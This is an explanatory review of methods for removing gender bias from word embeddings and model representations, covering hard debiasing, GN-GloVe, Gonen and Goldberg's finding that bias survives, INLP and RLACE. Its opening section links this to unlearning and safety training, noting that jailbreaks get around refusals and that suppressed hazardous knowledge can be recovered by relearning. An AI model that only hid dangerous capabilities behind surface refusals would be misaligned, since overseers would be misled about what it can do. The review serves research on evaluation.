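# Debiasing That Hides Bias, and What It Says About Superficial Safety Fixes

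## Background: representations, debiasing, and the difference between suppressing and removing

Debiasing means changing a machine-learning model, or the numbers it uses to encode words, so that it shows less social bias on a chosen measure. Much of the early work dealt with gender stereotypes in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, reported that the standard methods had mostly hidden this bias and that a classifier could still recover much of it. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, have since argued that safety training similarly stops a chatbot from displaying a behaviour but leaves in place whatever produced it. Both criticisms depend on the difference between suppressing something and removing it, and on a few ideas about how models encode language.

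### Words and texts as vectors

The list of numbers for a word is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. Software learns the vectors by analyzing which words occur together in a large body of text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a public embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. They scaled every vector to length 1, so that the similarity of two words is their inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Words with related meanings tend to score high.

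Differences between vectors carry meaning too. In this embedding, man − woman roughly equals king − queen, so simple arithmetic can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

A difference such as he − she also gives a direction in the space, the gender direction, written g when scaled to length 1. The component of a word w along g is w·g, which is positive if the word leans towards "he" and negative if it leans towards "she". When Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted occupations this way, homemaker, nurse and receptionist came out at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher near the "he" end. None of these words has a gender by definition, so the component can be used to measure bias.

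The direction that measures the bias also offers a way to get rid of it. Projection sets the component to zero:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

Afterwards the word is exactly as similar to "he" as to "she". The part of its vector perpendicular to g stays the same, and in a 300-dimensional embedding that part covers 299 dimensions.

An invented example with three dimensions shows why that matters. The first number is the gender component, and the vectors are (−0.6, 0.8, 0) for nurse, (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48) for receptionist and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for captain. Nurse has a similarity of 0.87 with receptionist and −0.36 with captain. Setting the first number to zero in all three vectors and rescaling them to length 1 changes these similarities to 0.80 and 0. The first number no longer reveals gender, but nurse is still much more similar to receptionist than to captain, so anyone who knows the gender stereotype for nurse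 can make a good guess at the one for receptionist.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished direct bias, which links a neutral word to an explicitly gendered one, from indirect bias, which links two neutral words to each other because of gender. For example, "receptionist" was among the occupations closest to "softball" on the line from "football" to "softball", and by their measure, gender accounted for 67% of that association. The figure was −1% for "pitcher", which is also close to "softball" but names a position in the sport.

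Today's language models build on the same idea but no longer use one fixed vector per word. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and start with an embedding for each. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers whose components add to it, so the vector after any layer equals the starting embedding plus the output of every component so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention components bring in information from other positions, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model computes them anew for each text, while its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, stay the same. "Representation" covers both word embeddings and activations.

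Researchers have also found that a concept sometimes corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in a model's activation space, and that moving activations along that direction changes the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not establish that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

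### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher runs a set of examples through the model, records the vectors at some layer, and labels each vector with the property, such as part of speech or gender. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the labelled vectors and tests it on others, without changing the model.

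A probe's score means little without something to compare it with, a point Belinkov illustrates with a hypothetical score of 87.8. A probe can decode a good deal even from the vectors of a randomised model, and a flexible enough probe can memorise its training examples. One remedy, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from the real one. Linear probes, which only compare a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold, tend to do better on this check than more complex ones. Debiasing studies can also compare the same probe's scores before and after the treatment.

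A high probe score against a proper control shows that a model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes two experiments with different results. One group used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at examples that test subject-verb agreement, so it was apparently using the information the probe had found. Another group deleted properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing an easily probed property sometimes had little effect on the model's predictions. Determining whether a model uses a given property therefore requires intervening on that property and observing what the model does.

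*Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the accepted view that a linear probe's failure to find a property is weak evidence that the property is absent, since it shows only that a linear classifier could not find it at the layer tested.

### How a language model acquires knowledge and loses it

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Most of the model's abilities come from this stage, including some its developers would rather it lacked. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples of a wanted behaviour, such as following instructions. Preference training then moves the model towards answers that people prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback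 (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Preference training is also a common way to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give this vulnerability as a reason to remove the dangerous knowledge from the weights altogether.

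Machine unlearning aims at that. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work served European privacy law, under which people can demand the erasure of their personal data. The goal in that setting has an exact form. Take a training set D and a part of it F, the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the treated model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the relaxed version that most research uses:

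Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the treated model, Θ_R is the retrained one, L is the distribution of models that the partly random procedure can produce, and τ is a tolerance. Retraining would meet the standard perfectly, but it is usually too expensive for a large model.

This definition is a poor fit for what safety researchers want, which is a model that doesn't know how to make a bioweapon, because nobody can list every passage that contributed to that knowledge. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who undoes a model's training on two pictures of circles. The model will still recognise circles, because the remaining data contains plenty of them. Removing the concept requires generalising from the two pictures to all circles. They propose calling the first operation "untraining" and reserving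 "unlearning" for the second. Yoon and colleagues propose nearly the reverse. They reserve "unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset, and they call lowering a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge "capability suppression".

Both papers use the same standard for comparison, a model that never saw the material, and this matters more than the disagreement over the word. Such a model would still get some answers right by generalising from other things it had learned. A treated model that fails or refuses every question has therefore overshot the target, and may have done so by some means other than forgetting.

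### Suppression, removal and how to tell them apart

A search engine can hide information without deleting it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on requests to hide links that appear in Google searches for a person's name. The court required Google to suppress the links in the versions of its search engine for EU member states, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. A user in Lyon who searches for the name sees no link, but she would see the same page if Google had deleted the data, so she can't find out which happened by searching from Lyon. An engineer with access to the index could check immediately, and someone searching from Canada may still see the link. Similarly, someone who tests a language model only by prompting it in the usual way can't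 tell whether something has been removed or only suppressed.

Suppression and removal differ in how much effort it takes to recover the information or ability behind an unwanted behaviour. After suppression, the behaviour no longer shows on the usual test, but someone can recover what was behind it with little effort. After removal, recovering it takes at least as much effort as teaching it to the model from scratch.

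Deeb and Roger offer a stricter definition of removal. If a model has truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, its weights should be the same as if the organization had dated from 1949, apart from the random variation of training. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, meaning that the weights after unlearning, U(θ), share no information with the answer, Y. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by attacking the model and checking what they can recover, which again depends on the attacker's effort. Measuring effort also allows for intermediate cases. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weaker but still present and an attacker has to work harder to recover it.

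Researchers look for what a treatment has left behind in four ways:

- They measure outputs, by prompting a model or querying an embedding and scoring the result. This shows what an ordinary user will meet, and it cannot distinguish a deleted record from a hidden one.
- They probe representations. A probe sees activations only, and Deeb and Roger point out that knowledge can survive in the weights where a probe misses it: probes score poorly on models treated with one popular unlearning method, yet jailbreaks still work on them.
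- They look at neighbouring vectors, for instance by counting how many of the words nearest to "nurse" carry a female stereotype. This catches indirect bias of the kind in the three-number example.
- They retrain the treated model briefly and watch whether the lost knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it. This is the relearning test.

The relearning test comes closest to the definition of removal because it measures how hard the information is to recover, but its results are easy to misread. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a common version that counts how many passes through the forgotten data a model needs to regain its old accuracy. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, and that a method that only slows fine-tuning would score well. They instead split the forgotten facts into two unrelated groups, retrain the model on one and test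 it on the other. If the model recovers the second group, the retraining cannot have taught it those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

Another solution is to put a control model that never saw the data through the same retraining. *UNO* (2025) did this with image generators, using 50 training steps on 20 examples. Every treated model recovered less of the forgotten material than the control on handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces, which means the face models had still contained the forgotten attribute. The models' behavior immediately after treatment did not predict whether they would recover more or less than the control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a treated model on harmless text also tends to revive the forgotten material, even when the text does not contain it.

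It is not obvious whether a finding about word embeddings bears on the safety training of modern models, since an embedding is a fixed table, while a chatbot computes and acts. There is also the historical question of whether anyone used the finding that way. Alignment researchers may have cited the 2019 result as a warning, adopted methods that fairness researchers had built, or run into the same problem without knowing about the earlier work.

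## Debiased word embeddings that kept their gender bias

When Gonen and Goldberg ran their experiments, two prominent methods existed for removing gender bias from word embeddings. One edits a finished embedding, and the other changes how the embedding is trained. Both are meant to shrink the component of gender-neutral words along the gender direction, and both did well on the tests their inventors chose.

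### Two ways to shrink the gender component

Bolukbasi and colleagues called their main method hard debiasing. To find the gender direction g, they took the differences within ten pairs of words, such as woman and man, daughter and son, or Mary and John, and computed the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten. They used ten pairs rather than just subtracting "she" from "he" because single words are noisy. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" has a use that "grandmother" lacks, as in grandfathering a regulation.

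They also had to decide which words to debias, since "queen" should keep its gender and "nurse" should not. They used a dictionary to list 218 words that are gendered by definition, then trained a linear classifier to find more, which brought the list to 6,449 out of 3 million words and phrases. They counted everything else as neutral, set each vector's component along g to zero and rescaled the vector to length 1.

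A further step, equalizing, handles the gendered pairs. "Babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by more than the gender direction could account for. Equalizing averages the parts of the two words that are perpendicular to g into one vector, ν, and then gives the words opposite components along g:

grandmother′ = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

grandfather′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

"Babysit" no longer has any component along g, so its similarity to both words is now the same, namely its inner product with ν.

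To check the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues had the embedding generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and showed each to ten American crowd workers. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

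Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had two complaints about this method. Any mistake in sorting words into gendered and neutral carries over into the debiased vectors, and some fields, such as medicine, need the gender information that the method deletes. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, modifies GloVe, a standard algorithm that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together. It reserves the last number in each vector for gender and trains the vectors to minimize a sum of three terms:

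J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective. J_D decreases as words that are male by definition move away from words that are female by definition in the last coordinate. J_E sums the squared component of each neutral word's remaining coordinates along a gender direction, which the algorithm re-estimates at the start of each pass through the data. Anyone who wants gender-free vectors can then drop the last coordinate.

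For occupation words, the average size of the component along the he–she direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing word pairs gendered by definition from those gendered by stereotype. In a test to find which of four word pairs was most like he–she, it picked the pair gendered by definition, such as waiter–waitress, 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard-debiased vectors.

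Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" refers to the CEO, which fits the stereotype. Changing "he" to "she" makes the sentence go against it. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program scored 30.2 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 with GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate, and 15.7 with hard-debiased vectors.

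### What Gonen and Goldberg tested

Gonen and Goldberg agreed that both methods work as intended on the gender direction, and called hard debiasing a perfect solution to that problem. But they objected that neutral words with the same stereotype might still be close together in the embedding space. They took the debiased embeddings that both teams had released and compared each with an untreated version. They left out words gendered by definition and labelled each remaining word as male-biased or female-biased by its projection on he − she *before* debiasing. They wanted to know how much of this labelling someone could recover from the vectors after debiasing.

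| Test | Google News vectors, original | Hard-debiased | GloVe vectors, original | GN-GloVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering the 1,000 most biased words (accuracy) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 unseen words (accuracy) | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Original bias against bias of neighbours (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same for professions only (correlation) | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

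The clustering test used k-means to split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups. K-means is an algorithm that groups vectors so that each lies close to the centre of its group. It was given no gender labels, so if the vectors had kept no trace of gender, its groups should have matched the labels for about half the words. On hard-debiased vectors, they matched for 925 out of 1,000, so gender was still the main division among these words.

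The classifier test uses labels. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which classifies a new vector by how close it is to certain training examples and can therefore draw a curved boundary. Hard debiasing raised the number of misclassified words from about 70 to about 445, and GN-GloVe raised it from about 54 to about 139.

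The two tests rank the debiasing methods differently, with GN-GloVe looking better on clustering and much worse on classification. This can happen because clustering depends on gender being the most prominent difference among the words, while a classifier can detect gender even when other differences are more prominent. GN-GloVe's gender coordinate may also contribute. Gonen and Goldberg do not say in the paper whether they dropped it before testing. If they kept it, some of the 96.53% would come from information that GN-GloVe stores there on purpose.

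The neighbour test measures bias by the percentage of a word's nearest neighbours that are male-biased or female-biased. The debiased "nurse", for instance, is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". If debiasing had scattered the stereotyped words, the correlations in the table between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours would have dropped towards zero, but most dropped only slightly. The largest drop was for professions under hard debiasing, where the share of variation the correlation accounts for fell from 56% to 37%.

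### Association tests

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three experiments that use the Word Embedding Association Test. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan modelled this test on psychology's Implicit Association Test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), an early draft of a 2017 *Science* paper. In the psychological test, people sort words as fast as they can. If a person is quicker when two ideas share a category, the experimenter infers that the person's mind links those ideas. The embedding test measures similarity between vectors instead of speed.

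It takes two sets of target words, X and Y (say, career words and family words), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, male names and female names). The association of one word w is the difference between its average similarities to the two attribute sets:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

Here cos is the similarity of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. It cannot exceed 2. The p-value is the fraction of many random shuffles of the target words between X and Y that produce a larger difference than the real sets.

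In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found effect sizes of 1.81 for linking men with careers and women with family, 1.06 for men with mathematics and women with the arts, and 1.24 for men with science and women with the arts. They also showed that some of the gender information in an embedding is accurate. A related score for 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations, according to US labour statistics. They concluded that an AI system that learns from human language cannot be entirely rid of prejudice and has to compensate for it.

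Gonen and Goldberg ran all three experiments on the debiased vectors with first names as the gendered words, since the debiasing methods already deal with words like "girl" and "brother". Every association was still statistically significant. The p-values for hard-debiased vectors were 0 for careers and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and the arts, and 0.0467 for science and the arts, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For GN-GloVe they ranged from 0.000077 to 0.0064. This is weaker evidence than the clustering, because a p-value can show that an association is unlikely to be chance but not how large it is, and Gonen and Goldberg give neither effect sizes nor the values before debiasing.

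Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, trained embeddings on a corpus of news text and applied a version of hard debiasing that removes two gender dimensions instead of one. In the two tests that use words like "he" and "sister", the effect sizes fell from 1.32 and 1.50 to −0.73 and 0.30, and neither was still significant. In the career–family test, which uses names, the effect only fell from 1.74 to 1.15 and stayed significant. When they added 5,000 paired names to the list of words to equalize, it fell to 0.59 and was no longer significant. So at least some of the bias that survived in the names experiments did so because the names were not on that list.

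*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that the Word Embedding Association Test can report bias in a perfectly neutral word when the male and female attribute words differ in frequency. When the test compares only two words, one in each target set, the effect size is always 2 or −2. The paper showed that "door" came out as significantly more male than "curtain" with one pair of attribute words, and significantly more female with another. Gonen and Goldberg's results are less arbitrary because their sets have about eight words each, but their clustering and classifier tests are better evidence because they avoid these problems.

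### Why the bias survived

An invented embedding with only two dimensions is enough to show how a classifier can recover gender after projection. The first number is again the gender component:

| Word | Before | After projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| engineer | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| captain | (0.5, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |

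Someone who knows that nurses are stereotyped as female and engineers as male can see that the second number is positive for one word and negative for the other. They can then use that rule to classify "receptionist" and "captain" correctly. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier did this on a larger scale, learning from 1,000 words and generalizing to 4,000. A clustering algorithm would find the two groups in this example without being told any of the stereotypes.

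Suppose that "engineer" had started at (0.6, 0.8) and "captain" at (0.5, 0.9). Projection would have made "engineer" identical to "nurse" and "captain" identical to "receptionist", so no classifier could have told the words in either pair apart. Projection removes gender completely only if the rest of the vector has no statistical connection to it. In real embeddings there is a connection, because a word's vector reflects all the contexts in which the word appears. "Delicate" and "math" are neutral by definition, but people use them in different contexts, and those contexts are gendered.

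Gonen and Goldberg wrote that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". A word's projection on he − she is a good indicator of that association because it correlates with many other differences between stereotypically male and female words. Setting the projection to zero leaves those other differences in place.

It is also possible to work out how little projection changes. The similarity of two words w and v splits into two parts:

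w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

Here w⊥ and v⊥ are the parts of the vectors perpendicular to g. Projection deletes only the product (w·g)(v·g). Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the gender components of the 327 occupation words in their embedding average 0.08 in absolute value. For two words with components of that size, the deleted product is about 0.006, on a scale where identical words score 1. Even if both had a component of 0.3, their similarity would change by only 0.09. The final rescaling to length 1 alters these figures slightly. Most words therefore keep almost the same neighbours as before, which is why Gonen and Goldberg say the surviving similarities follow "almost by definition".

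Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection works under certain conditions. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as man and woman if its co-occurrence statistic is the same with both. For embeddings like GloVe, projecting out the difference between the two words is then equivalent to training on a corpus in which every other word is unbiased in this sense. The conditions include not rescaling the vectors to length 1 beforehand and removing every direction that the chosen pairs span, not just the main one. Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues carried it out meets neither of these conditions.

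The two papers don't contradict each other, because the theorem covers only the chosen word pairs. If policewoman − policeman points in a slightly different direction from woman − man, a word that is unbiased with respect to the second pair can still be biased with respect to the first. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. Even a perfect projection guarantees equal treatment only for particular pairs of words, and the dispute is over whether that is an adequate definition of an unbiased embedding.

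### Limits of the 2019 result

The extended version of the 2016 paper had already named this phenomenon indirect bias, listed reducing it as a goal of debiasing, and claimed in its discussion that hard debiasing reduces it significantly. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge the earlier name in a footnote, where they object that the 2016 paper treats the problem mostly as a nuance and does not measure its extent before and after debiasing.

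The footnote is right about the evidence, though it omits that Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed a formula for indirect bias. It compares the similarity of two words before and after projecting out g, and counts the relative change as the part due to gender:

β(w, v) = (w·v − similarity after projection) / w·v

This formula can't measure the bias that remains after debiasing. Once two words have no component along g, projecting them again changes nothing, so β is zero for every pair of neutral words, including "nurse" and "receptionist" in the two-dimensional example. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that they lacked a ground truth for indirect bias and offered only the softball example. After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations closest to "softball". "Bookkeeper", which was among the ten most female occupations in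 the original embedding, only moved from second place to fourth.

A more serious limit is the choice of words. For hard debiasing, the clustering test uses the 1,000 most biased words out of a vocabulary of 26,189, or about 4%, and the classifier test uses about 19%. Less biased words would presumably be harder to sort. Some of the most biased words are also linked to gender by meaning rather than stereotype. The most female-biased words in the hard-debiased vocabulary include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", alongside "petite" and "sassy". An unprejudiced embedding would still place "bra" near "breastfeeding", so the 92.5% overstates how much stereotype was left. The results for professions are a better guide, because the definition of a profession such as nursing or engineering doesn't specify a gender. For professions, the correlation after hard debiasing was still substantial, at 0.606.

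All the labels also come from the original gender direction. This is reasonable, since Gonen and Goldberg wanted to know whether the bias that researchers already measured was gone, but their tests therefore cannot detect a stereotype that the direction missed.

Gonen and Goldberg argued that the leftover information could do harm, but did not test this. They called gendered analogies "party tricks" and said that the real worry was a program that learns to discriminate through words with implicit gender. Their example is a résumé classifier that never sees an applicant's gender but learns from biased past decisions to favour men, using stereotypical cues in the text. Their experiments show that such a program would have plenty of cues to use, but not whether it would use them. Later researchers have gathered evidence on that question from applications, and the pronoun results from Zhao and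 colleagues suggest that the answer varies. Hard debiasing cut the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences by about half, even though Gonen and Goldberg could still recover most of the gender information from vectors treated with the same method. The other half of the gap may come from what was left in the vectors or from the text used to train the pronoun program, and the experiment does not separate the two.

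### Attempts to pass the new tests

Researchers soon adopted the clustering and neighbour tests as targets. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), typical of the methods that kept projection and added to it, projects out one more dominant direction of the embedding before applying hard debiasing. It uses the clustering test to choose that direction.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues, including Gonen, tried changing the training text. An existing method copied the corpus, swapped gendered words in the copy, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" became "the man cleaned the kitchen", and trained on both versions. They found that this also failed to remove indirect bias. One reason is that an improved variant of the method leaves pronouns unchanged when they refer to a named person, to avoid calling Elizabeth "he". A sentence about Tom, a successful and powerful executive, therefore goes into the copy unchanged,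 which strengthens the link between "he" and "executive". To fix this, they swapped names as well. They matched the 2,500 most common American names for each gender by how frequent and how gender-specific they were, and applied the swaps to each document with a probability of one half. On their measure, this reduced the clustering of biased words by gender by an average of 49%, which they described as a partial solution.

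That method changes the contexts from which the vectors are learned, which probably explains why it affected neighbouring words when projection did not. It also requires retraining the embedding, and half of the clustering remained.

Other researchers dropped the assumption that gender lies along straight lines. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) reports that a nonlinear method improved significantly on earlier ones in the clustering-based tests. But accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative was 80.9% with ordinary GloVe vectors and 68.5% with the debiased ones. When gender is spread through much of a word's meaning, removing more of it risks removing some of the meaning too.

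*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the clustering test on the most stereotyped professions, where 50% accuracy would mean no bias. Most of the earlier debiasing methods it tested did no better than the original embeddings. The paper's two methods lowered the accuracy to about 60% and 57%.

As with the methods they replaced, a good score on one test is weak evidence that any of these methods will pass another. A clustering accuracy near 50% shows that k-means cannot find the gender groups, but a classifier trained on labelled examples might. Later work on concept erasure tries to avoid this problem by specifying a class of classifiers in advance and proving that none of them can recover the concept.

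## Concept erasure with mathematical guarantees

Gonen and Goldberg, who made the 2019 criticism, helped answer it by working on the first widely used method of concept erasure. Goldberg already had a reason to want a proof and not just a good test score, because in 2018 he and Yanai Elazar had found that a popular way of removing information from neural networks could look perfect by its own measure while leaving much of the information in place.

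### What a fresh classifier recovered

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried adversarial training on tweets. Their network had an encoder, which turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier, which used the vector to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the same vector. During training, a layer between the adversary and the encoder reversed the sign of the adversary's error signal, so the encoder learned to produce vectors on which the adversary failed. The race labels were rough because they were predicted automatically from the author's location and dialect. Each label applied to half of the tweets, so a guess would be right 50% of the time.

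The vectors still contained information about the author's race after 50 passes through the data, although the adversary's accuracy of 49.0% suggested otherwise. Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% when they used tweets not used in the adversarial training. In another task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier was right about race 63.1% of the time. Without an adversary, the figures for the two tasks were 64.5% and 71.5%, so the training had removed some of the information, but the adversary's score did not show how much remained.

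Making the adversary stronger didn't solve the problem. Elazar and Goldberg increased its hidden units from 300 to as many as 8,000, gave it more weight in training, and used several adversaries at once. Five adversaries brought the sentiment figure down to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. When they made race and sentiment correlate in the training data, larger adversaries left more information behind than the standard one.

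It isn't clear why the adversary missed so much. Overfitting doesn't explain it, since new classifiers could also recover race from the training tweets. Restarting the adversary at intervals did not help. Rare words probably contributed, because the encoder gets few chances to adjust its vectors for them. Elazar and Goldberg advised ignoring the adversary's score and checking the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

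### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, combined adversarial training's use of learned classifiers with the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), does not assume that the researcher knows where gender is in the embedding. For a property with two values, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. The classifier learns a direction w, and its decision about a vector x depends only on w·x.
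2. Project w out of every vector, as hard debiasing does with the gender direction. The classifier then gives the same answer for every word.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project out its direction as well, and continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

The vectors x for which w·x = 0 form the nullspace of a linear classifier with weights w, which gives nullspace projection its name. The goal is linear guardedness, which Ravfogel and colleagues defined to mean that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the representations better than a guess made without them.

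One pass is usually not enough, because other classifiers can still work after the first is disabled. Suppose each word has two numbers, and the female-biased and male-biased groups are equally large and normally distributed. Female-biased words average (2, 2) and male-biased words average (−2, −2), but within each group the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 4. The best linear classifier relies mostly on the less variable first number, so its direction is (4, 1), and it is right about 87% of the time. Projecting out (4, 1) leaves only the direction (−1, 4). The two groups still have different averages along it, so a new classifier is right about 65% of the time. A second pass would fix this, but it would delete the last remaining dimension and everything else it encoded.

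Ravfogel and colleagues compared removing ten directions learned by INLP from GloVe vectors with removing ten directions taken from gendered word pairs such as woman–man. A linear classifier still recovered a word's gender bias 80.7% of the time after they removed the word-pair directions, but only 54.4% of the time after they removed the learned ones. Running 35 passes of INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

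Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated the tests from *Lipstick on a Pig*. K-means clusters no longer matched the gender groups, with the overlap falling from 100% to 0.31% on a standard measure, and none of the three name-based association tests was still significant. The neighbour test hardly improved. The correlation between a profession word's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The researchers expected this because they had only aimed to stop linear classifiers.

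They then tried INLP on a practical task, predicting a person's profession from a short online biography. Their dataset had 393,423 biographies covering 28 professions, which BERT, an early transformer language model, turned into vectors. They measured bias by the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For surgeons, this is the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. They combined the gaps for all professions into one number with a root-mean-square average. Using 300 classifiers, INLP cut this number from 0.184 to 0.095, while the accuracy of the profession classifier fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

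### Finding the one direction that matters

Each pass of INLP deletes a direction that may also carry other information, so researchers looked for a way to remove gender in a single step. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, described the task as a game between a linear classifier θ and a projection P that deletes a fixed number of directions:

min over θ, max over P: Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

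Here yₙ is the label of the vector xₙ, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. In the game, the classifier is trained to minimize the total loss, and the projection P is chosen to maximize the loss of the best classifier that can be trained after projection. INLP only minimizes the loss, then deletes whatever direction the classifier uses.

This is adversarial training again, but with a linear classifier and a linear eraser. The best projection P is hard to find because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, called R-LACE or RLACE, allows such mixtures during the search. The classifier and the eraser take turns improving, and in practice the result is close to a proper projection.

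A classifier could identify gender from BERT vectors of the biographies 99.32% of the time, while always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time. Deleting one direction with INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 98.98%, while deleting one with RLACE reduced it to 52.48%. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to do as well, which lowered profession accuracy from 79.14% to 71.94%, compared with 78.86% for RLACE. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained BERT with an adversary, the older method. The adversary's final accuracy was close to that of guessing, but new classifiers identified gender more than 99% of the time, a far worse failure than Elazar and Goldberg had found in tweets.

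Removing gender information from a model's vectors did not always make its decisions much fairer. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, RLACE reduced the accuracy of gender classifiers from 96.89% to 54.59%, but the gap in true positive rates between genders only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the relationship between the two measures was unclear.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler method, mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It projects out the difference between the two groups' average vectors. In the two-number example, that difference lies along (1, 1). Projecting it out leaves the direction (1, −1), along which both groups average zero, so one pass is enough.

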